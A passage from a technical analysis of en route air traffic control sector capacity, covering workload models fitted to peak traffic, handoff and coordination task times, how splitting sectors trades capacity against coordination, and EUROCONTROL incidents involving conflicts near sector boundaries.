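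Welch required the calculated capacity to exceed the recorded peak on at least 95% of sector-days, because an ordinary regression would estimate typical traffic instead of capacity. From the combinations of task times that met this condition, he chose the one with the smallest average gap between capacity and peak, which kept the estimate close to the highest observed traffic. There were four unknowns with forty possible values each, so a computer could try all 2.56 million combinations. The 95% threshold is a convention, and using 93% or 97% changed the fitted values but not his conclusions about which type of work was largest.

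The best combination gave the 2015 values used in the worked example above. With those values, a team with 17 cruising aircraft in the average sector would spend 48% of its time on recurring work and 6% on handoffs. Conflicts take the largest share of the team's time only in small sectors near capacity, such as those under 2,000 cubic nautical miles. In the 2007 study, conflicts took the largest share at every sector size.

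Welch compared the full model with three simpler ones, each fitted to the same data in the same way.

| Model | What it uses about each sector | Fitted handoff time | Mean gap between capacity and peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring work only | Share of aircraft changing altitude | – | 6.94 aircraft |
| Monitor Alert rule, refitted | Transit time | 26.5 seconds | 6.76 aircraft |
| All three types of work | Transit time and volume | 4.8 seconds | 6.19 aircraft |
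| Full model | Transit time, volume and share changing altitude | 3.2 seconds | 5.87 aircraft |

The gaps are large for every model, mostly because sectors often had too little traffic to reach capacity, so even a perfect estimate of capacity would be far above their peaks. The full model does better than the refitted rule by 0.9 of an aircraft, a modest gain for the extra data it needs. The fitted handoff time also depends heavily on the other terms in the equation. It falls from 26.5 seconds to 3.2 as conflicts, recurring work and altitude changes are added to the equation to explain the same peaks.

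The table below shows the capacity of a block of 40,000 cubic nautical miles, calculated from the 2007 and 2015 values, as one sector, four sectors and sixteen sectors. Every sector is 10,000 feet deep and four times as long as it is wide, with cruising aircraft flying along its length at 550 knots. Cutting a sector into four of the same shape takes one cut across the flow and one along it.

| Sectors | Volume of each (cubic nautical miles) | 2007 values: aircraft per sector | 2007 values: total | 2015 values: aircraft per sector | 2015 values: total |
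|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 29 | 29 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 | 63 | 20 | 79 |
| 16 | 2,500 | 8 | 129 | 13 | 214 |

Returns diminish in both cases. With the 2007 values, the first three added teams add about 11 aircraft each and the next twelve about 5 each. With the 2015 values, they add about 18 and 11. But the totals for sixteen sectors differ by two-thirds, and the whole difference comes from how researchers interpreted peak traffic in busy American sectors in the same decade.

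### What peak counts leave uncertain

Lack of demand is the largest problem, because a sector whose traffic peaks far below its capacity gives almost no evidence of where the limit is. In the 2015 data, the most common gap between a sector's calculated capacity and its peak traffic was five to six aircraft, which occurred on 942 sector-days. The gap was less than one aircraft on only 376 sector-days. One sector in the Houston centre had a calculated capacity 23 aircraft above its peak.

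This affects large sectors more than small ones. Welch, Andrews and Post (2010), in *Validation of EnRoute Capacity Model with Peak Counts*, fitted an earlier version of the model to 790 sectors, once for the whole country and once for each centre. Sectors in the Boston, Washington and Atlanta centres came closest to the capacity implied by the national fit. These centres have many small sectors around busy airports, where workload limits traffic more often than demand does. Many sectors in the Miami centre, which covers large stretches of ocean, never came close. Capacity estimates for large sectors are therefore largely extrapolated from small ones. If large sectors can hold more aircraft than the records suggest, dividing them adds less capacity than the fitted equations imply.

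The peaks were also brief. Welch's report includes a second-by-second record of New York sector 34 on 1 July 2007. The sector's Monitor Alert value was 15 and its calculated capacity was 18. That evening it held 16 or more aircraft for two minutes and 18 for 36 seconds. Across all thirty sectors at the New York centre that day, no peak above 13 lasted more than 2.2 minutes. The fitted capacities therefore describe what an experienced team can handle on a good day, and the load it could sustain for an hour is probably lower.

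The same record helps explain why the two studies disagree. The New York sector averaged 15.4 aircraft over the five minutes around its peak, so the 2007 study's method would have given a peak between two and three aircraft lower than the 2015 method. That would make small sectors appear to handle fewer aircraft in the 2007 study, as they do in the table above. The difference in method can't be the whole explanation, because the 2007 study gives the largest sector more aircraft than the 2015 study does.

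The Monitor Alert rule also influenced the data that Welch used to improve on it. If managers act when a sector approaches 18 aircraft, few sectors will record 25, even if their teams could handle that many. The unadjusted rule lies above the recorded peaks on 88% of sector-days, and adding three aircraft to every value raises this to 97%. Welch argued that the influence was limited because managers could adjust the values, large sectors rarely had enough traffic to reach them, and the rule was too generous to restrict traffic in the smallest sectors. The 2010 study supports him on small sectors, where the rule's values usually exceeded the observed peaks. The rule may still have had more influence on the peaks in medium and large sectors. Welch himself thought managers' use of the rule probably explained why the refitted version did better than the model with recurring work alone.

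Welch also removed 248 sector-days, 2.7% of the total, because their peaks exceeded the full model's calculated capacity by more than four aircraft. He plausibly attributed them to oceanic and airport-approach sectors with extra staff or special designs. However, he then compared all four models on the remaining data, which favours the full model to some degree because he had used it to choose what to remove.

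Several quite different sets of task times fit almost as well as the best one. The mean gaps for 38 other combinations were within 1% of the smallest, a difference of about 0.06 of an aircraft. Their handoff times ranged from 1.6 to 5.8 seconds, and the two at the ends of this range differed by as many as five aircraft for sectors with short transit times. Welch gave these two little weight because more than thirty other combinations fit better. That is a fair reason for choosing the best fit for the country as a whole, but cuts across the flow produce short sectors, where the fits differ most.

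Even with perfect counts, a comparison of small and large sectors could misjudge the effect of splitting one. Designers draw small sectors where traffic is dense, close to airports and full of aircraft climbing and descending, so some of the difference in capacity may come from harder traffic rather than size. Welch allowed for altitude changes in his equations, but not for merging routes, restricted areas or other things that make a sector difficult. Small sectors may therefore show less capacity in the data than the halves of an easy large sector would have. On the other hand, designers often stretch busy sectors along the main routes to save handoffs, and a hasty split may produce much less convenient shapes. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the peak counts do not show which is larger.

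### Sectors before and after a split

The obvious remedy is to measure the capacity of the same airspace before and after a split, but no published American study appears to have done this. The closest case is the pair of splits at the Jacksonville centre in January 2025, but the FAA's capacity figures for them are planning values, not observations of how many aircraft the new teams could handle.

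The FAA compared average sector loads from 23 January to 24 February 2025 with those from the same weeks of 2024, so any change in traffic between the two winters would also affect the result. The comparison doesn't include delay records, so it can't be used to tell whether more flights got through.

Data for a better study were hard to find even inside the FAA. Hanson and colleagues reported in 2016 that the agency's delay database assigned delays to centres, not sectors, and that the agency did not keep the traffic forecasts that had prompted managers to act. Researchers could therefore see how many aircraft had been in a sector, but not how many would have been there if managers had not intervened.

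Jacksonville would still be a good place to measure the effect of a split. The slides describe the old Sector 30 as routinely over capacity, so it had the steady surplus of traffic that most sectors in the Lincoln Laboratory data lacked. Minute-by-minute counts from the months before and after the split, and the delays that managers imposed on flights through that airspace, would give a much more direct estimate of what the extra team added.

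## The cost of handoffs and coordination between sectors

Computers have cut the routine work of a handoff to a few seconds for each team, but a conversation between teams takes much longer. Published estimates of handoff and coordination time per flight range from about 3 seconds to more than 40, largely because they cover different tasks. Under some of the higher estimates, adding another sector boundary across the traffic flow adds no capacity.

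### The steps of a handoff

*Atlanta Center Upgraded Third Generation Enroute ATC System Operations* (Couluris, Johnson and Procter, 1977) lists the tasks in a handoff and the minimum time each takes. The researchers, at the Stanford Research Institute under contract to the FAA, timed most of the tasks with stopwatches at the Los Angeles centre. Each sector team had a radar controller, who talked to the pilots and decided how to separate aircraft, and a data controller, who looked after flight plans and phoned other sectors. The table shows the handoff of one aircraft across one boundary.

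| Step | Who does the work | What the team does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Team giving up the aircraft | Marks the flight's paper strip after the computer has offered the aircraft automatically | 1 second |
| Acceptance | Team receiving it | Accepts by keyboard or trackball and marks its own strip | 3 seconds |
| Frequency change | Team giving it up | Radios the new frequency to the pilots, hears their reply and marks the strip | 5 seconds |
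| First call | Team receiving it | Answers the pilots' call and marks the strip | 5 seconds |
| Review | Team receiving it | Compares the flight with the rest of its traffic | 20 seconds if a possible conflict appears |

Since every sector both receives and hands off each flight, the first four steps take a team 14 seconds per flight. Radio calls take 8 of those seconds, marking strips takes 4 and keyboard work takes 2.

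Robertson, Grossberg and Richards (1979), in *Validation of Air Traffic Controller Workload Models*, used average message lengths from a large set of New York recordings to test the same type of model at the Chicago centre. The controller's and pilot's parts of the two radio exchanges total 9.6 seconds, close to the 8 seconds in the Atlanta study. This agreement supports only the radio times, because Robertson and colleagues took their keyboard and strip times from the Stanford work.

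Automation had already removed the slowest part of the routine, the conversation between two sector teams about a handoff. The phone call took 7 seconds, and the radar and data controllers then needed about 3 seconds to pass the message between them. Couluris and colleagues counted those 3 seconds as 6 because they occupied both controllers, which brought the total to 13 seconds of work for each team. Automatic offers and silent acceptances made this conversation unnecessary for most flights. Displays that replace paper strips would remove another 4 of the 14 seconds, leaving mostly radio work.

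The review is harder to time because much of it is silent. The Atlanta study allows 20 seconds for noticing and assessing a possible conflict, and another 20 to 40 for resolving it. Experienced controllers usually gave the necessary instruction on the aircraft's first call, five minutes or more before the two aircraft would have come too close. The study doesn't give a time for a review that finds no conflict, but the receiving team still has to learn where the flight is going and what is near it, which the previous team already knew. Each added boundary requires this work again, and measurements that start with a call or a keystroke leave it out.

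### Point-outs, requests and releases

If an aircraft will briefly clip the edge of a neighbouring sector, the team handling it can keep control by making a point-out, which means showing the aircraft to the neighbouring team and getting its agreement. In the Atlanta study, this takes the first team 20 seconds and the neighbouring team 15. The total of 35 seconds is more than twice the 14 seconds the neighbouring team would spend accepting the aircraft and handing it on. But with a point-out, the pilots don't have to change frequency and the neighbouring team doesn't have to take responsibility for the flight.

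Pilots also ask for a different level or route, perhaps to avoid turbulence. A simple change of level takes 8 seconds, or 22 if the team must also amend the computer's flight plan and phone the next sector. A change of route takes 10 seconds alone and 34 with the amendment and the call. The neighbouring sector's team spends about 11 seconds approving an instruction that affects it.

A release lets the receiving team turn, climb or descend an aircraft before it crosses the boundary. Without one, the team may be talking to a flight that it cannot yet manoeuvre, which matters more in a short sector because the aircraft will soon leave it. Neighbouring teams can agree on standing releases so that they don't have to phone each other about every flight.

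Coordination is also harder when controllers work in different facilities. Two controllers in the same room can look at each other's displays or ask each other questions. *User-Efficient Airspace Boundary Specification for Air Traffic Control Facilities* (2013), a MITRE paper, estimates that two facilities usually need 5 to 30 minutes to negotiate a traffic restriction, such as a minimum spacing between successive aircraft. They generally leave it in place for hours. Because nobody can predict the ideal spacing that far ahead, they settle on round figures of 10, 15, 20 or 30 nautical miles.

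Facilities also write fixed altitudes into their agreements so that handoffs stay orderly if communication fails. These restrictions reduce the need for controllers to talk to each other, but aircraft burn more fuel because they have to level off early or cruise at inefficient heights. An airspace may therefore seem to have little coordination work because the restrictions have replaced it with extra fuel costs for airlines.

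Part of the cost is extra staff. At the Chicago centre in 1978, a coordinator might work between an arrival sector and the several sectors feeding it. In extremely busy periods, a third controller sometimes joined a sector team to take over phone calls, keyboard entries and coordination. A comparison of splits that counts only the two-person teams would miss these people.

### How many handoffs a flight meets

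The number of handoffs depends on the direction of the split as well as the number of sectors. When a block of airspace is split into n sectors end to end along a route, each flight on that route makes n − 1 handoffs inside the block, plus one on entering and one on leaving. When the sectors lie side by side, a flight that keeps to its route makes no handoffs inside the block. A split by altitude adds a handoff only for flights that climb or descend through the new boundary.

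Traffic flying in all directions falls between these cases. If straight tracks cross a block at random and the block has no indentations, the average number of handoffs per flight is twice the total length of the internal boundaries divided by the length of the block's outer edge. A square block 100 miles on each side has an outer edge of 400 miles. A 100-mile boundary through the middle adds an average of half a handoff per flight. A second boundary at right angles to the first makes four sectors and raises the average to one. In a grid of n equal squares, the average is √n − 1.

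| Sectors | End to end along the flow | Square grid, flights in all directions | Side by side along the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 64 | 63 | 7 | 0 |

The figures are handoffs per flight inside the block. In the grid, each flight crosses √n sectors on average while n teams share the work. If handoffs were the only work, four times as many teams could handle only twice as many flights. Fixed routes and altitude changes would alter the averages, but the comparison shows why designers try to align sector boundaries with the main traffic flows.

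MITRE's traffic records show that a flight between large American airports passes through two to eleven control facilities, not counting towers. The median is six for the main airlines, which means at least five handoffs between facilities. There are more handoffs between sectors, since most en route facilities divide their airspace into many sectors.

### When splitting defeats itself

Hopkin argued in 1982 that making sectors smaller becomes self-defeating once the added coordination exceeds the other work saved. The argument is logically sound, but Mogford reports it in one sentence, without measurements or an estimate of the sector size at which this happens, so that report doesn't establish whether real sectors have reached that point.

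In the worked example above, splitting four sectors into eight frees 30% of each team's time, or 5.4 seconds for each of the roughly 200 flights an hour that pass through every sector. One spoken exchange takes a team 13 seconds by the Atlanta figures, so the split would gain nothing if two flights in five needed one more spoken exchange in each sector than before. With the workload values from 2007, the split saves 4.3 seconds per flight, and the gain would disappear if one flight in three needed the extra exchange.

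Those proportions are high for a good day, when the computer passes most flights silently. They are much easier to reach when storms push aircraft off their planned routes, or when a hasty split puts a boundary where two streams merge. Hopkin's condition may therefore hold for a sector on some afternoons and not on others.

Around New York, coordination work grows with the number of parties. In most large terminal areas, the approach facility can agree a traffic restriction with one en route centre in about five minutes. Three centres meet over the New York approach facility, so it needs at least a three-way conference call, and negotiations among five parties are common. Going from three parties to five raises the number of pairs that may need to agree from three to ten. These calls are between facilities rather than sectors and concern traffic flows rather than single flights, so the example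 shows how coordination work can grow but not how much a new sector adds.

The Atlanta study is more favourable to splitting. Couluris and colleagues found that, for the traffic expected in the early 1980s, adding sectors would help more than enlarging teams. But they judged that the centre could at most double its number of sectors efficiently. They based that limit on a review of the airspace and its operations, not on a calculation of where coordination would cancel the gain.

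### Handoffs and controllers' ratings of workload

The most direct evidence on handoffs that Mogford reports comes from a simulation Stein ran in 1985. Ten controllers each worked a series of one-hour sessions with low, moderate or high traffic, and rated their workload once a minute by pressing one of ten buttons. Stein then looked for the traffic measures that together best predicted the ratings. He found four, in this order: how closely the aircraft clustered in a small part of the sector, the number of outbound handoffs, the total number of flights handled, and the number of inbound handoffs. Together they had a multiple correlation of 0.85 with the ratings, so they accounted for about 72% of the variation.

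That figure describes all four measures together, so it cannot be read as the effect of handoffs. Each flight through a sector brings two handoffs, so the counts of handoffs and flights rise together. Stein also deliberately varied the amount and clustering of traffic, so it is unsurprising that clustering came first. The simulation is good evidence that controllers feel busier when more aircraft come and go, but it does not show how many seconds a handoff takes or what happens when the same traffic crosses more boundaries.

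Controllers name coordination as a source of difficulty. In Schmidt's 1976 survey, point-outs and other coordination ranked just below the handoff in difficulty. In 1989 Grossberg asked 97 controllers at the Chicago centre what made their sectors hard to work, and frequent coordination was among the five factors they cited most often. A 1993 study by Mogford and others at the Jacksonville centre also listed coordination as a factor in complexity. But the best predictor of the sector ratings there was a combination of complex routings, the spacing and sequencing of aircraft, and congested radio frequencies. Coordination may have added little to the prediction once those three were included, or it may have been greatest in the sectors where those factors were.

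### What the estimates include

Estimates of handoff workload differ partly because some include all the routine work a flight brings, while others include only the work of its entry and exit.

| Seconds per flight | Origin | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| 51–101 | Couluris and colleagues, seven Atlanta sectors | All routine work of both controllers, but not conflicts or scanning |
| 28–46 | Schmidt, 1978 simulations | Routine work, including some monitoring and spacing |
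| 32 | Monitor Alert rule, as Welch interprets it | All work, as if each flight brought a fixed amount |
| 15 | Welch and colleagues, 2007 fit | Entry and exit, with heavy conflict work and light recurring work as separate terms |
| 14 | Couluris and colleagues, stopwatch times | The four routine steps only |
| 3.2 | Welch, 2015 fit | Entry and exit, after conflicts, recurring work and altitude changes have taken their shares |

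Welch derived the 32 seconds from the linear part of the Monitor Alert rule. He simplified the rule to 1.5 aircraft for each minute of transit time, or one flight every 40 seconds, and assumed that the team can work for 80% of that time, which gives 32 seconds. The FAA's figure of 36 seconds does not include this allowance. By Welch's interpretation, every sector below the rule's upper limit can handle the same 90 flights an hour, whatever its size.

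Schmidt's figures are smaller than the Atlanta totals, partly because the Atlanta study adds the time of two people. The Atlanta totals range from 51 seconds, for a sector of high cruising traffic, to 101 seconds, for a low sector outside the main Atlanta flows. The four handoff steps account for about a quarter of the 51-second total and a seventh of the 101-second total. Most of the remaining time goes to climb clearances, headings, flight-plan changes and coordination. Splitting a sector repeats the four handoff steps in full but only some of the other work.

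The fitted figures describe whatever part of the workload falls as aircraft stay longer in a sector, after accounting for the other terms in the equation. They do not come from timing controllers.

Controllers can also overlap tasks, such as accepting one aircraft on the keyboard while listening to the pilot of another. Robertson and colleagues often computed more than 15 minutes of work in a 15-minute period because they added up the times of simultaneous activities. A sum of task times can therefore overstate the time a handoff uses. This would explain part of the gap between 14 seconds and 3.2 seconds, but not all of it, because only one person can speak on a frequency at a time and the two radio exchanges alone take about 8 seconds.

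The next table applies the different figures to the block in the worked example, which cruising aircraft cross in 872 seconds. All the cuts run across the traffic flow. The third row uses the 14-second handoff time from the stopwatch study and keeps the 2015 values for everything else, so it tests the effect of handoff time alone and is not fitted to traffic data.

| Handoff time and other work | 1 sector | 2 sectors | 4 sectors | 8 sectors |
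|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, other work as in 2015 | 21.1 | 35.7 | 57.8 | 89.9 |
| 3.2 seconds, other work as in 2015 | 19.5 | 31.7 | 48.5 | 69.8 |
| 14 seconds, other work as in 2015 | 15.5 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 36.3 |
| 15 seconds, other work as in 2007 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 24.3 | 28.6 |
| 32 seconds, no other work | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |

The figures are total occupancies, and the last row omits the Monitor Alert rule's ceiling. If handoffs took no time, the first split would add 14.6 aircraft. At 3.2 seconds it adds 12.2, or five-sixths of that gain. At 14 seconds it adds 7, about half of it, and under the 32-second rule it adds none.

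The third row probably understates capacity. If the model were refitted with the handoff time fixed at 14 seconds, the other values would have to be lower to match the peaks that sectors actually reached. Even so, repeated splits would almost certainly add less capacity than the 2015 values imply, because those values allow too little time for handoff radio calls, and the eight-sector case has the most of these calls.

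### Conflicts or handoffs in very small sectors

Welch found that in very small sectors near capacity, conflicts take the most time. He noted that this contradicts the conventional view that handoff work sets the smallest practical sector size, and he cited a 1989 MITRE report by Mundra for that view. The two may describe different airspace, since Mundra's report concerns terminal areas, near airports, while Welch's equations describe en route sectors.

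Welch's equations make it possible to locate the disagreement. Conflict work exceeds handoff work when

N + 1 > τt × (Q/T) / B

The symbols are the same as in the workload equations above, and τt is the handoff time. Q/T, the volume divided by the transit time, equals the sector's cross-section multiplied by the speed of the traffic, so splitting the sector across the flow does not change it. In a sector 20 nautical miles wide and 10,000 feet deep, with aircraft flying at 450 knots, controllers spend more time on conflicts than on handoffs when there are more than two aircraft, if a handoff takes 3.2 seconds. If it takes 14 seconds, the threshold is 12 aircraft.

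Suppose this sector is 30 miles long. The handoff time is disputed, and it affects whether conflicts or handoffs take up more of the team's time. If a handoff takes 3.2 seconds, the sector reaches capacity at about nine aircraft, with conflicts taking up 42% of the team's time and handoffs 12%. If a handoff takes 14 seconds, the sector reaches capacity at between six and seven aircraft, with handoffs taking up 39% and conflicts 22%.

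Two good arguments support Welch's position. In the 2007 fit, handoffs took 15 seconds, but conflicts still took the largest share at every sector size because conflict work was also heavier. And the eight sets of values with errors within half a percent of his best fit's agree with it on the relative importance of conflicts and handoffs across the country.

Slightly worse fits do not all give the same result. In one that Welch set aside, with a handoff time of 5.8 seconds, handoffs take more of the team's time than conflicts in the average sector at every level of traffic. Among the good fits, those with longer handoff times also have smaller effects of altitude changes, so the data separate the two poorly. The 5.8-second fit is only about 0.06 of an aircraft worse than the best one. That difference is weak evidence for a claim about what limits the smallest sectors, especially since the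 chosen handoff time is shorter than the radio calls.

His finding that recurring work dominates in average-sized sectors is much more reliable. Allowing for a 14-second handoff would quadruple the share of handoffs from 6% to 24%, which is still half the 48% for recurring work.

### Coordination that grows with traffic or weather

All of these estimates treat the handoff time as constant, but some of the limited evidence on busy periods suggests that it rises. Mogford describes a 1971 study in which Soede and colleagues recorded an approach controller's work on 134 flights. The more messages the controller exchanged with other aircraft, the longer it took to transfer a flight to the tower's frequency. Communication with other sectors was also correlated with conflicts. These correlations come from approach control, where traffic bunches on the way to a runway, so they show that the pattern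 exists but not how strong it is en route.

Sperandio found in the 1970s that as traffic grew, controllers considered fewer details of each flight and switched to procedures that took less effort. Busy controllers may therefore shorten their calls and drop optional coordination. This keeps their workload down, but pilots may lose a direct route or a better altitude, a loss that workload figures don't include.

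If the time per handoff grows with the number of aircraft, N, it could explain part of the workload that Welch attributed to conflicts. If that time is proportional to N, handoff work is proportional to N²/T, where T is the transit time, while conflict work is roughly proportional to N²/Q, where Q is the sector volume. Sectors with small volumes also tend to have short transit times, so it is hard to tell the two kinds of work apart from peak counts. A fit that assumes a constant time per handoff would then count the growing part as conflict work.

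When a sector is split across the traffic flow, labelling its workload as conflict resolution or coordination makes no difference to the forecast, because both terms shrink in the same proportion when volume and transit time are halved. The label does affect the choice of remedy, since a tool that helps controllers resolve conflicts would do little for a sector whose real difficulty was the number of calls to its neighbours.

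Weather is a clearer omission. Welch thought it unlikely that storms had affected many of the busy days in his data. When storms block the usual routes, aircraft cross boundaries in unexpected places, and the teams have to agree on each deviation. Welch wrote that coordination is fairly straightforward in good weather and that handoffs become harder to automate in bad weather. His figure of 3.2 seconds, and the gains from splitting that follow from it, therefore apply only to good weather.

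The Chicago tests also left out much of the difficult coordination. Robertson and colleagues excluded periods when a third controller was helping the radar controller, because the recordings could not show who had done what. They also dropped conversations between controllers in the same room, reasoning that these were for checking and coordination and did not fundamentally add to the work. In the Atlanta study, such conversations took up 6 of the 13 seconds in a spoken handoff.

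### Data link and electronic coordination

Data link sends instructions to the cockpit as text instead of speech. Radio calls make up most of the remaining work in a handoff, so data link could remove more of it than any further change on the ground. Some en route centres now use data link to send frequency changes. None of the times above reflects this, since the newest comes from 2007 traffic.

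In 1977, Couluris and colleagues projected that the Atlanta centre, with the equipment of the time, could keep delays at their existing level until 1983 by splitting sectors and employing 65% more staff. Electronic flight data would extend this to 1986 with only 42% more staff. Automatic conflict warnings and closely spaced parallel routes would extend it to 1989, and data link in every aircraft would extend it through 2000. These projections came from a workload model that assumed the new equipment would work as planned. The researchers doubted whether controllers who stepped in only for exceptions could keep enough of the traffic in mind.

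Electronic handoffs add more capacity when the airspace is divided into more sectors. In the comparison above, removing a 3.2-second handoff raises the capacity of the single sector by 8% and that of the eight-sector block by 29%. If the handoff takes 14 seconds, the gains are 36% and nearly 150%. A trial of data link in one large sector would therefore be a poor guide to its value in a row of small ones. Real gains would be smaller than these figures, because someone must still read the messages and the receiving team must still review the flight.

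## Conflicts near boundaries and the smallest workable sector

The workload equations assign the same amount of work to every conflict, wherever in the sector it happens. A conflict near a boundary usually takes more work, because the two aircraft may be talking to different teams. Each split adds boundary, which increases the share of conflicts that need two teams. In a small enough sector, the team can resolve almost no conflicts without involving neighbouring teams.

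### Two teams and one conflict

When two aircraft conflict in the middle of a sector, both are on the same frequency. The controller sees that their paths will cross, chooses one to turn, climb or descend, gives the instruction and checks that it works, without needing another controller's agreement.

When two aircraft conflict near a boundary, one pilot may still be talking to the neighbouring team. Each controller may see both aircraft on the screen but can instruct only one. The teams have to notice the same problem and agree which aircraft will move. If the turn or climb takes that aircraft into the neighbour's airspace, the neighbour also has to check the manoeuvre against traffic that the first team isn't watching.

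Based on the 1977 Atlanta task times, one team needs 40 to 60 seconds to handle a conflict in mid-sector. When a conflict near a boundary involves two teams, a second assessment and 13 seconds of conversation for each team raise the total to 86 to 106 seconds, about twice as much. This estimate adds separate task times and assumes that the teams understand each other the first time.

Teams can create conflicts near a shared boundary when they act without agreeing on a plan first. The SKYbrary article *Conflicts with Adjacent Sectors* describes two controllers who each turned an aircraft towards their shared boundary. Both aircraft stayed in their own sectors but came too close to each other. In another case, two teams each acted on the same conflict without telling the other and created a new one.

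In the United States, the FAA's *Radar Separation*, part of its manual for controllers, requires a team that has not coordinated with its neighbour to keep its aircraft at least 2.5 nautical miles from the boundary in most en route airspace. If both teams do so, their aircraft are at least 5 miles apart, the normal en route minimum. The distance is 1.5 miles for controllers using a single radar less than 40 miles away, where the minimum is 3 miles. It rises to 5 miles when the neighbouring team separates its traffic without radar. A team therefore can't act alone in a strip along the boundary, though flights still cross routinely because a handoff is a form of agreement.

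EUROCONTROL's *Operational Safety Study* (2015) shows how agreements between teams fail. The agency had reviewed serious incidents with six air traffic control organisations in 2012 and made conflicts with adjacent sectors one of its five safety priorities. The study describes 22 incidents. In at least five, the team responsible for the airspace was talking to neither aircraft.

One of these involved four sectors. A Boeing 777 was flying level at 30,000 feet in Sector X, whose team had already passed it to Sector Y, the next sector north. A small business jet was approaching from Sector T in the west, also at 30,000 feet, and its crew wanted to climb. Sector T's team arranged to send the jet directly to Sector Z, which began at 31,000 feet, although the level they agreed on belonged to Sector X. Sector X's planning controller approved the arrangement but did not record it, so the jet stayed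 greyed out on the screen of that sector's radar controller. Y's team controlled the 777 and Z's team controlled the jet, and neither knew about the other aircraft. Sector T's radar controller noticed the conflict and warned Y's planner, and X's planner overheard and warned Z's. Both planners then had to pass the warning to the radar controllers beside them, who turned the two aircraft away from each other.

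In a similar case, a controller expected a B-1 bomber to climb over a sector and sent it straight to the sector above. The bomber was setting out on a flight of 3,000 nautical miles and climbed at only about 500 feet a minute, so it was still in the lower sector when it met a Boeing 737. The lower sector's team had already handed off the 737. The controller who saw the problem phoned that team, which then had to phone the two teams talking to the aircraft. The aircraft passed within 3 nautical miles and 600 feet of each other.

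Both incidents began with shortcuts. One team handed over an aircraft before it had left the sector, and another skipped a sector to save a handoff. Such shortcuts are probably more tempting when a flight will spend only a minute or two in a sector. EUROCONTROL found that the four most frequent contributing factors were early transfers, missing coordination, misunderstood coordination and poor plans that nobody corrected. In one misunderstanding, a controller agreed to something "after the A320", meaning only that the A320 had to be taken into account. The other controller thought nothing would happen until the A320 had passed.

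A recent split can contribute to these failures, because the new team may not yet have a full picture of the traffic. But the study selected severe incidents and gives no rates by sector size, so it can't show how much more often they happen in small sectors.

### How the boundary share grows

In a square sector with sides of length L, the part more than a distance d from every edge is a smaller square with sides of L − 2d. The share of the sector within d of an edge is therefore

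boundary share = 1 − (1 − 2d/L)²

The table uses d = 2.5 nautical miles, from the FAA rule, and d = 10, which researchers have used to illustrate how far routes should lie from a boundary. The last two columns give the share of aircraft pairs in different sectors when the aircraft are 5 or 40 miles apart.

| Side of sector (nautical miles) | Time to cross at 450 knots | Airspace within 2.5 miles of an edge | Airspace within 10 miles of an edge | Pairs 5 miles apart in different sectors | Pairs 40 miles apart in different sectors |
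|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3 minutes | 10% | 36% | 6% | 46% |
| 50 | 6.7 minutes | 19% | 64% | 12% | 81% |
| 25 | 3.3 minutes | 36% | 96% | 24% | 100% |
| 12.5 | 1.7 minutes | 64% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

The last two columns assume that aircraft are spread evenly over a large grid of equal squares. If two aircraft are a distance r apart in a random direction, and r is no longer than L, the chance that they are in different squares is

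(4/π)(r/L) − (1/π)(r/L)²

Controllers in the Atlanta study usually acted at least five minutes before two aircraft would have come within 5 miles of each other. At a closing speed of 440 knots, the figure Welch and colleagues first used, two aircraft on a collision course are about 40 miles apart at that point. A square sector 25 miles on a side measures 35 miles along its diagonal, so the two aircraft can't both be inside it.

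Boundary conflicts are therefore normal in small sectors, even when the aircraft would meet in the middle. The team can accept flights well before they reach the boundary, agree on a solution with the neighbouring sector, or wait until both aircraft have arrived, which leaves less time to act. The calculation exaggerates the difficulty for aircraft flying in the same direction, which close slowly and may share a sector for a long time. It also ignores routes, and designers can keep busy crossings away from sector edges.

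A sector's shape also affects how much of its airspace lies near a boundary. A sector 50 miles square has 19% of its airspace within 2.5 miles of an edge, while one of the same area that is 100 miles long and 25 miles wide has 24%. Stretching a sector along the main flow reduces handoffs but leaves less room on either side of the flow.

In the worked example's row of eight sectors, each sector is less than 14 miles long, so most conflicts would involve two teams. If every conflict there took twice as much team time, the eight teams could handle 56 aircraft at once under the workload model, instead of 70. Splitting four sectors into eight would then add capacity for 8 aircraft instead of 21, assuming conflicts in the four-sector version took no extra time.

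Boundary conflicts could also make the return negative. With the 2015 values, the team time per conflict would have to triple before eight sectors handled fewer aircraft than four. With the 2007 values, which give conflicts more weight, it would have to slightly less than double. The Atlanta times suggest about that increase, so the smallest sectors in such a row may add nothing even when handoffs go smoothly.

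### Time and room inside a sector

A team has to accept each flight, understand where it's going, give any instructions it needs and pass it on. By the Atlanta figures, accepting a flight, answering its first call and dealing with one conflict take 48 to 68 seconds. An instruction also takes time to work. An aircraft that turns 20 degrees at 450 knots moves sideways about 2.6 miles a minute, so it needs nearly two minutes to get 5 miles off its original path.

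A team that starts the sequence when an aircraft enters its sector needs about three minutes to finish, and the aircraft flies 21 to 23 miles in that time. In a shorter sector, the team must either start before the aircraft arrives, which requires a release from the previous team, or leave part of the job to the next team.

In an incident described by EUROCONTROL, a light aircraft called its next sector before leaving the previous one, and the new controller cleared it to descend from 24,000 to 22,000 feet. An Airbus A320 was flying below it at 23,000 feet in the previous sector, partly hidden on the screen by the light aircraft's label. The planning controller happened to move the label and saw the A320. In his surprise, the radar controller stopped the descent at 23,000 feet, the same level as the A320. The two aircraft came within 3.7 miles and 800 feet of each other.

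Changing an aircraft's altitude often resolves a conflict faster than turning it. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft gains or loses the required 1,000 feet in 40 seconds. But the new level must be free and within the sector, so a shallow sector gives the team fewer options. A short flight path through the sector also makes it harder to fit in a climb.

A sector needs room around the points where routes cross. If two routes cross 5 miles from a boundary, the same 20-degree turn can take an aircraft out of the sector in about two minutes. Moving the boundary away from one crossing may bring it closer to another, so a small sector with closely spaced crossings may have no good place for its boundary.

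The supply of radio frequencies limits the number of sectors in a region. An aircraft at 35,000 feet has radio line of sight to the ground up to about 230 miles away, so sectors hundreds of miles apart can't normally use the same frequency at the same time. Narrower radio channels can make room for more sectors, and data link can replace some of the speech, but neither gives aircraft more time in a sector.

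### Constraints in sector-design research

Researchers have written many programs that draw sector boundaries automatically, and each needs some definition of an acceptable sector. Flener and Pearson (2012), in *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation*, found nine kinds of constraint in this literature. Three of them affect the smallest workable size:

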